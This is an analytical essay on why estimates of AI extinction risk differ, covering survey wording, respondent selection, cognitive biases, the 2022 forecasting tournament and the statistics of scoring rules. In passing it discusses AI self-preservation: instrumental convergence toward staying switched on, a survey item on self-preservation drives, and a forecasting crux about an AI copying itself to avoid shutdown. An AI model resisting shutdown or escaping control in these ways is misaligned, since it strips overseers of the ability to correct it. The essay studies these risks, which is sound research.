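Published estimates might also act as anchors. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' general question. Their median answer was 10%, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A human researcher who remembers an earlier survey might start from its result too. AI Impacts could test this by showing half of its respondents the median from an earlier survey before asking for their estimates.

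### The ends of the scale

A percentage scale leaves little room to express a very low probability of extinction. Suppose everyone in a group puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 but feels they should answer in whole percentages. If three-quarters of them write 0% and a quarter write 1%, the mean is 0.25%, which is 25 times their actual estimate.

Careless answers have a similar effect, because someone whose belief is close to zero can make a large error only by answering too high. If 95 people answer 0.1% and five misread the question and answer 50%, the mean rises to 2.6%, while the median stays at 0.1%. This is a good reason to report the median of a survey about a rare event, but not to ignore the mean, since the five people who answered 50% may have understood the question and be worried.

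Asking for odds of "1 in X" can push answers too low. X has no upper limit, adding three zeros takes no effort, and people commonly say "one in a million" to mean that something practically never happens. A person who means "very unlikely" could write 1% on one form and one in a million on another, a 10,000-fold difference, without changing their mind.

Many people also dislike answering 0% or 100% because it sounds closed-minded. Psychologists have studied such habits mainly with ordinary questions. The tournament's survey results are what we would expect if these habits also affect answers about extinction, but the survey couldn't separate their effect from that of the examples.

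### "Fifty-fifty" as a way of saying "no idea"

In surveys on other subjects, people choose 50% much more often than 45% or 55%. Some people who answer 50% think the event is as likely as not, but others mean only that they don't know. Treating both kinds of answer as probabilities can greatly overstate the expected risk of a rare event. If nine in ten people answer 10% and the rest answer 50% because they have no idea, the mean is 14%.

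This might partly explain why AI researchers gave a higher mean for the general question than for the long-run one, where they divided 100% among five outcomes. "Fifty-fifty" is a more natural answer when the question is whether a catastrophe will happen than when there are five outcomes to consider. The published averages aren't enough to confirm this, but researchers could check with a follow-up question asking everyone who answers 50% whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are unsure.

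### Tiny probabilities

People often ignore a small risk until someone mentions it, and then treat it as larger than it is. Many homeowners on a flood plain never think about floods, but the same people may pay more for a lottery ticket than it is worth on average. In studies of gambling, a stated 1% chance tends to influence choices more than it should. People may know the chance is only 1% and still give it too much weight. But they also misjudge how likely things are, and the Americans in Slovic and colleagues' research tended to overestimate rare causes of death.

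A similar pattern is plausible for AI. Someone who has never considered extinction by AI acts as if the probability were zero. When a survey asks about it, the question suggests that sensible people take the possibility seriously, and 2% may feel like a cautious answer. But being asked can't be the whole explanation, because the tournament's organisers asked about extinction just as directly in the follow-up, and the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

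### Showing people what they said

One easy remedy is to translate each answer into another format and let the person revise it. Someone who answers 2% could learn that this is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the chance that a given person will be killed by lightning. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million could learn that this is a third of the chance that a random newborn will become president. Either person might find the comparison absurd and change their answer.

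The comparisons could themselves anchor people's answers, so a survey should use both common and rare events and vary them between respondents. The result deserves more trust if people end up with similar answers whichever format they saw first. If they don't, reporting their median to the nearest percentage point would overstate how precise their beliefs are.

The question's format probably matters most for people who think the risk is low. "Very unlikely" can become 1% on one form and one in a million on another, but a person who has thought about AI for years and considers extinction as likely as not would probably give the same probability on both, whether written as 50% or 1 in 2.

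## Are experts biased by psychology or by who gets asked?

Critics of both high and low estimates often call the experts biased, which can mean three things. The people who answered may not represent experts in general, in which case even a carefully worded question gives a misleading result. They may reason badly about the risk. Or they may misstate their beliefs because of what colleagues, employers or the public would think of them.

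Evidence for one of these complaints does little to support the others. A skewed sample gives a false picture of what experts believe, but it has no bearing on whether they are right. Surveying every AI researcher in the world would fix the sample, but the answers would still contain any mistake they all share. Similarly, people who answer anonymously don't risk embarrassment, but they can still make errors in reasoning.

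### Who answers

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a median of 10%. The comparison is rough, because the summit question set a deadline and covered every cause, not only AI. One attendee was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

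The lowest answer at the summit was 5%. People who put the risk at one in a million rarely spend their careers trying to reduce it, and would probably not have been invited. One critic guessed that the circle of people invited accounts for about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

Specialists can be more worried than other people because of what they learned in their field or because worried people were more likely to enter it. Dentists worry about sugar more than other people do, mostly because of what they have learned about teeth. Theologians believe in God more often than chemists do, but they usually believed before their training. To find out which pattern AI safety follows, researchers would need to record people's estimates before they enter the field and again some years later.

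A one-evening version of this took place at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then a host questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience joined in at the end. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares the anonymous answers of the 89 who completed a survey both before and after. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it.

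| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have moved most because the arguments were new to them, or because they had less reason to doubt a confident speaker. A control group that heard an equally confident sceptic would help separate these explanations. The fall among experts comes from two people.

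The same survey shows how strong selection can be. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association asked 273 students about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. AI advanced between the two surveys, and few attendees at the talk were undergraduates, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend a talk about a book with that title.

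### The make-up of the 2022 tournament

Selection may also have affected the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Anyone interested could respond to *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an invitation on the effective altruism movement's online forum, by filling in a form about their views on existential risk. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many consider AI one of the greatest dangers. Of the experts who took part, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-run questions.

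The AI experts' median for extinction by AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To see how much of this gap attendance might explain, suppose that everyone who had attended a meetup put the risk at 10% and everyone else put it at 1%. The experts' mean would be 4.8% and the superforecasters' 1.8%, but both medians would be 1% because fewer than half of each group had attended. Real opinions varied far more, so attendance could have moved the medians too. It could account for the whole gap only if the attendees gave higher answers than nearly everyone else. The 42% attendance figure for experts also covers experts on nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, so the share among AI experts may have been different.

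In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection also inflates forecasters' estimates, because the forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism. The 9% figure suggests that this overlap was small among the tournament's superforecasters, though people can share a movement's ideas without attending its meetups.

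Even among people who work on AI safety, the average estimate can depend heavily on who is asked. In 2021, an employee of MIRI asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their developers or users intended. The 44 who replied gave a median of 30%. Respondents from MIRI averaged 80%, and those from OpenAI about 21%. Another survey published that year asked a similar group about existential catastrophe from AI. Its median was only 10%, even though the question included deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher.

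MIRI staff made up 19% of those who named an employer in the survey with the 30% median and 2% in the survey with the 10% median. But leaving out MIRI staff and everyone who didn't name an employer only reduces the 30% median to 26%. The answer format may have mattered more. The survey with the 10% median offered a list of probabilities with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, while the other let people write any number.

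### The people who don't reply

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but even a modest difference can change the result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are worried about extinction. If 20% of them and 6% of the others reply, the survey has 60 worried respondents and 42 unworried ones. The response rate is about 10%, and 59% of respondents are worried, nearly twice the true share of 30%.

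Surveys could also make experts look less worried than they are, because sceptics annoyed by talk of doom might be eager to say so while worried researchers might have no time to respond. Organisers could find out which way the bias runs by paying a random sample of non-responders enough that most reply.

Statisticians can correct for a known imbalance by giving underrepresented groups more weight. Suppose meetup attendees give an average extinction estimate of 20% and everyone else gives 4%. If 42% of the sample has attended a meetup, the sample mean is 10.7%. If only 5% of the whole profession has attended, the corrected mean is 4.8%. The correction works only if the people who replied are typical of their group, and somebody still has to choose which profession the sample should represent. AI researchers know how the systems work, but whether an AI could defeat human resistance also depends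 on armies, governments and supply chains.

### Biases in both directions

Psychologists have documented dozens of ways people misjudge risks. Some would make estimates of P(doom) too high and others would make them too low, but few of these biases have been tested on AI experts.

| Possible bias | Likely effect on P(doom) | Evidence among AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid stories | Usually higher | Conjecture, based on studies of everyday risks |
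| Belief that one's field will change the world | Higher | Conjecture |
| Signalling commitment to AI safety | Higher | Conjecture |
| Looking for support for existing beliefs | More extreme | Indirect evidence from the 2022 tournament |
| Expecting life to go on as normal | Lower | Some forecasters start from slow change, which may be reasonable |
| Optimism | Lower | Conjecture |
| Commercial interest | Lower | A small difference in one survey, possibly chance |
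| Fear of ridicule | Lower | A few personal accounts |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts' estimates are inflated. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues keep reinforcing that belief. Believing that AI is so powerful makes it natural to think its effects might be terrible. In the smaller AI safety community, they add, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. All of this is plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure how much any of it affects the estimates.

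The same career choice could also lower an estimate. Someone who has spent 20 years building AI has a strong motive to believe the work won't kill everyone, and may be used to seeing technical problems solved with effort.

In a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, Yudkowsky described several reasons why people might underestimate a catastrophe. One is that people treat the worst disaster they remember as an upper limit on what can happen. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so it may seem impossible. A related tendency, normalcy bias, leads some people to carry on as usual during the early stages of a disaster. Optimism bias is harder to apply to extinction, because it often means thinking that accidents and illnesses happen to other people, and extinction would kill everyone.

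The best evidence of biased reasoning comes from the tournament, in which months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues think people may have searched for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely when a wrong forecast would not soon embarrass them.

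This explanation fits the data, but so does a more flattering one. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating other participants' worry is harder to explain this way, because it is a mistake regardless of what happens with AI. But people can misjudge their colleagues' opinions and still be right about AI.

### Tools or agents

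Experts may also disagree because some have never come across the main arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, most of them academics. About 10% of the 1,090 people he emailed replied. Respondents rated how well they knew various technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

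One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to think others overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

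Field concludes that experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off. The other expects advanced AI to be an uncontrollable agent with a drive to preserve itself. Selected answers from his survey suggest a less tidy division:

| Statement | Agreed | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
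| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the last, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. These people think others exaggerate the danger and also that researchers should worry about it. Tool-like beliefs tend to go together, but so do height and weight, which don't divide people into two groups. Many of the experts may fall somewhere between the two camps.

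People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as you would expect if commercial interest shaped their views. But they were also slightly less confident that people could turn off a misbehaving AI. Every industry average in the survey is a multiple of 1/14 and every safety average is a multiple of 1/7, so the survey probably included 14 people from industry and seven safety researchers. With groups this small, the difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, which funded the study.

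Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. Only 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. That 15% is three or four people. People may also read the safety literature because they already worry about AI.

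He tested the effect of reading directly by giving each person one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were too small to distinguish from chance. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether a literature is convincing. At Harvard, people who knew the arguments well also gave much the same estimates before the talk as people who didn't. But everyone there had chosen to attend, so there could be a link between familiarity and concern among AI researchers in general that didn't show up in that audience.

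### Eighty hours of argument

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the disagreement, weeks of careful discussion should bring people closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) summarises a project that tried this, and the full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

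The worried group's median for existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much experts in general disagree, but the fact that it persisted is informative. According to the institute, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the worried group's summary of its own position began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version left this out.

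Participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. This is partly because a person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 1.2% chance to any finding that would raise their estimate to 10%.

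The groups were much closer about the long run. The worried participants gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%, though this question also included outcomes milder than an existential catastrophe. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed most about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

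The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining gap to differences in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Each group had chosen a different reference class for AI. Possible psychological explanations for those choices, such as normalcy bias among the sceptics or a weakness for dramatic stories among the worried, can't establish which class AI belongs to.

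The worried participants' greater use of theoretical arguments may not reflect personality either. As a commenter on the summary pointed out, a sceptic can simply say that nothing like this has ever happened. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will come, which usually takes several steps. Researchers would have to watch the same people debate something other than AI to find out whether the worried participants favour such arguments in general.

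### What people are willing to say

Some experts may state a number they don't believe. One researcher in the field recalled giving unusually low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI to people who might find high ones off-putting. He noticed this only after two such conversations. He also answered 65% honestly in a survey, but felt uneasy because he expected respected colleagues to answer 10%. A tournament participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that others saw published estimates of 5% and 10% as extreme and didn't want to seem crazier than that.

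Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the opposite of these accounts, that people use high numbers to show commitment. Both could be right in different settings. A high estimate might win a researcher approval at a safety workshop but damage their credibility in an ordinary university department.

Other people's behaviour can also change what someone believes. Yudkowsky's chapter describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke began to fill a waiting room. 75% of people waiting alone reported it, but only 10% did when they waited with two actors who ignored it. AI researchers might take their colleagues' calm as a sign that there is no danger, while the colleagues are doing the same. The same habit could spread alarm among people who are openly afraid. The experiment didn't involve AI experts, so it shows only that such an effect is possible.

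In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI. This could reflect a desire to fit in, but it is also sensible to pay attention when well-informed colleagues change their minds.

Survey designers can measure opinions that people hide. They give a random half of the respondents a list of four unrelated statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "AI is more likely than not to cause human extinction". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the extra statement, yet nobody has revealed their own answer. Comparing that 30% with the share who agree when asked directly would show how much people hold back or exaggerate.

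### Why a biased person can still be right

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. A nervous passenger who always thinks the plane is about to crash will be right if the engine is on fire. If researchers worry about extinction because they read too much science fiction, that explains their worry but doesn't show that AI is safe. An engineer's arguments that AI is safe aren't wrong just because the engineer owns shares in an AI company.

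Evidence of bias justifies giving a person's opinion less weight. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and then ask an expert. The table shows what we should believe afterwards, depending on how readily that expert warns of danger.

| Expert | Sounds the alarm if the danger is serious | Sounds the alarm if it isn't | Our belief after an alarm | Our belief after reassurance |
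|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 70% | 30% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Inclined to alarm | 95% | 70% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Always alarmed | 100% | 100% | 10% | Never happens |

If someone is always alarmed, their alarm isn't evidence either way, so an estimate that started at 10% should stay there rather than fall. But reassurance from an expert inclined to alarm is stronger evidence than the same reassurance from an even-handed one. By the same logic, a warning deserves extra attention if it comes from someone who would lose money or friends by giving it.

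Anyone who corrects for bias has to consider biases in both directions. Suppose a group estimates the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If vivid stories have doubled the group's odds, the corrected estimate is 11%. If fear of ridicule has also halved them, the two effects cancel out and the estimate returns to 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters might have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside, again placing the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. An estimate of the risk made this way would be too low whenever the neglected biases matter.

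Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning that people can find a psychological error behind almost any idea they dislike. He advises critics to deal with an opponent's factual mistakes first, and asks why the psychology would matter if there were none. It still matters for P(doom) because facts alone don't determine the estimate. A reader can check Carlsmith's premises and multiply his probabilities without knowing anything about him, but his 40% for the difficulty of alignment is a judgement. The more an estimate depends on such judgements, the more reason a reader has to ask who made them and what might have influenced them.

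## Can a track record or a pooled forecast show whom to trust?

People can trust a weather forecaster with a long record of accurate forecasts, whatever the forecaster's politics. A similar record for AI catastrophe would make experts' motives much less important, but no forecaster can build one for an event that happens at most once. Researchers have instead tried checking forecasts of nearer events, rewarding people for predicting one another's answers, and averaging many opinions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did all three.

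### Four months of forecasting

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, to forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and discussed them in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

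The medians below come from the summary of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. An AI catastrophe here means that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
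| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but by 2100 it is only about eight times as high, so a large part of their disagreement is about how soon the danger could come. They largely agreed about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

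Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Some commenters on the announcement blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply. By then he had forgotten the details. Another had wanted to set up calls. According to a third, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the institute's smaller project in 2023 included video calls and far more hours per person, and the two sides still hardly moved, so the format can't be the main reason.

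### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI: its scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

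| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

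The AI results favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the four outcomes are independent. If they were, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the actual results would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. Someone who had trusted the groups equally would now favour the experts by 98 to 2. But the outcomes aren't independent, because the same rapid progress in language models probably lies behind all four. If we count them as a single surprise and use the average probability in each column, the ratio is only 2.5, and the same person would favour the experts by about 72 to 28.

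Even the larger shift has little effect on the estimate of extinction. Weighting the estimates of 3% and 0.38% equally gives 1.7%. Weighting them 72 to 28 gives 2.3%, and trusting only the experts gives 3%. Shifting the weights also assumes that people who predict test scores better also predict extinction better, which the tournament gives no reason to believe. Across all participants, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with estimates of any long-term risk.

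That finding doesn't prove that good forecasters have no special insight into extinction. Even with data from all 169 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to stand out from chance. A score based on 38 questions also depends a lot on luck, which would hide part of any real connection, and skill at forecasting hydrogen prices may be irrelevant to AI. Still, the finding gives no support for dismissing either the worried or the sceptical participants as bad forecasters.

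Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. They succeeded partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would also predict that humanity will never go extinct, and it would score perfectly on that question for as long as humanity survived.

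The choice of track record also matters. A commenter on the tournament pointed out that the group Samotsvety and the pooled forecasts of Metaculus were among the standout performers in forecasting contests run by Scott Alexander, and that both give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. He warned that this is a tiny sample and that he was inclined to notice the pattern because he shares their view.

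### What a score can detect

Forecasters measure accuracy with scoring rules. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.01. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Both rules are proper, which means people get the best score on average by stating what they really believe.

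Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1% and another gives it one in a million. On the logarithmic score, the second forecaster does better by 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and worse by 9.2 if it does. The second forecaster would therefore need about 900 such non-events to make up for one event that did happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes exaggerated forecasts of rare events practically undetectable. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always states the true probability, and the second does the same but says 1% whenever it is lower than that. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before we could be 95% sure that the first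 would have the better score.

This depends on the thought experiment's assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. Most of the variation in their scores is then luck, because one may get easier questions. In a real tournament, people usually answer the same questions. The following calculation for shared questions is not from the essay.

Let ε be the second forecaster's lowest answer, here 0.01. If an event's true probability p is below ε, the first forecaster's average advantage on that question is

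p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

The advantage is zero on every other question. Averaged over all questions, it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. The number of questions needed for 95% confidence is about

N = 1.645² × variance / advantage²

where the variance measures how much the difference between the two scores varies from question to question.

| | Variance of the difference | Questions needed |
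|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 1/2 | About 2 billion |
| The same questions | ε²/4 | About 11/ε², or 110,000 |

The first row is higher than the published figure, which was meant only to give the order of magnitude. When both forecasters answer the same questions, they give identical answers 99% of the time, so luck on the questions where they agree affects them equally and cancels out. This reduces the number of questions needed even more for the Brier score, from a trillion to about 80,000. The formula treats luck as a bell curve, which makes its result slightly too low when only five or six of the rare events would happen. An exact calculation for the logarithmic score gives about 140,000 questions, which would take 19 years at 20 a day.

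Only one in 100 of the imagined questions is about an event unlikely enough to expose the second forecaster. The test would be much shorter if organisers asked only about events that the first forecaster considers one-in-a-million chances. The second would answer 1% every time. If none of 300 independent events of this kind happened, the result would count against the second forecaster, because it would have only a 5% chance of occurring if the 1% figures were right. Testing someone who never gives a probability below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 questions.

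A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their stronger objection is that an excellent record on elections wouldn't make a forecaster believable about an alien landing. Similarly, 300 correct forecasts that bridges wouldn't collapse would show that someone can estimate small probabilities well, but not that they understand superintelligence.

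Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the heavy penalty for low forecasts encourages unsure people to report the high end of their range. In a footnote, they say more precisely that the best answer is the mean of the probabilities the person considers possible. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should therefore say about 1%. The mean may be much higher than the median of a lopsided range, but reporting it isn't an exaggeration, because the person should also use the mean to make decisions.

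### Bets nobody can collect

Scoring rules don't work for forecasts of extinction itself, because organisers can award prizes only if people survive. Whenever people survive, a forecast of 0% gets the best score, so a forecaster who cared only about the prize would answer 0% whatever they believed.

Ordinary bets have the same problem, but paying in advance helps a little. A sceptic could give £100 now to a worried person, who would promise to repay more in ten years if everyone is still alive. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 30% would break even by repaying £143. Someone who puts it at 1% would break even at £101.01, and someone who puts it at 0.01% would break even at £100.01. A small change in interest rates, or a slight doubt that the other person will pay, matters more than that £1 difference. Such bets can at most separate people who are very worried from everyone else.

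*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The prize doesn't depend on the event, so the organisers can pay it straight away.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other might encourage honest work. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful research, and they would win by agreeing on any of these. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and that anyone who does it will reach the same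 answer, they have to do it too if they want to win.

A more general version assumes that each forecaster studies the question and gets an estimate that is imprecise but right on average. Each forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the average of the other forecasts. Since the others' estimates are also right on average, a forecaster's own estimate is the best guess of both, and the forecaster has no reason to state anything else.

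The reasoning fails if everyone's estimate is wrong in the same direction, because the method rewards forecasters for agreeing, whether or not they are right. Suppose the true risk is 5%, but everyone's research leads them to estimate about 0.5%. They will all report roughly 0.5%, predict one another's answers well and win prizes for it.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group could win a prize for being close to the real outcome, a second could win one for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate and both beat the third. On another measure, which used each person's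 whole range of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder when trying harder helps. Someone who looks up oil prices will probably learn something about what they will be four weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings anyone closer to the true risk from AI. They also point out that the tournament's published medians are now obvious numbers to agree on. If a forecaster privately believes the risk is 5%, expects everyone else to answer 0.38%, and cares equally about the truth and the prize, the best answer under the model is the midpoint, 2.7%.

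The method can also discourage people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make this unlikely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. But many disagreements about AI concern whether an argument is convincing. If all 50 people read an argument and reject it, someone who correctly accepts it will lose.

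The tournament used a variant of the method for questions beyond 2030, in which participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, the 20% of superforecasters who predicted the groups' answers most accurately gave a median probability of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for the top 20% of experts was 0.24%. Both medians are lower than those of their full groups.

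People's scores for predicting others' forecasts don't show that the most perceptive people worry least. The top-scoring fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts because they better predicted other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which improves the scores of those who hold the majority view. In a tournament where most answers are low, this favors people with low estimates.

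Predictions of other people's opinions are also easy to mistake for the opinions themselves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting such an error about a survey question that asked forecasters to predict other experts' views.

### What averaging can't remove

Combining forecasts worked well on the tournament's short-run questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, roughly the difference between an average performer and one in the top sixth. The median was probably also more accurate than predicting no change, but not more accurate than extending the trend.

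Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, some too high and some too low. It does nothing about a mistake that everyone makes. If s is the typical size of each person's own error, b is the error they share, and n is the number of people, the typical error of the average is

√(b² + s²/n)

Suppose each forecaster's individual error is typically a factor of ten in either direction, and all the forecasters also share an error of about a factor of three.

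| People | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | A factor of 13 |
| 10 | A factor of 3.9 |
| 100 | A factor of 3.2 |
| 10,000 | A factor of 3.2 |

Averaging the forecasts of ten people removes most of the error that averaging can remove, and adding more people after 100 removes almost none. Averaging can't remove error that the forecasters share, as on the four AI questions in the tournament, where both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. For weather or elections, forecasters can estimate this shared error from past results and correct for it, but nobody can measure it for extinction.

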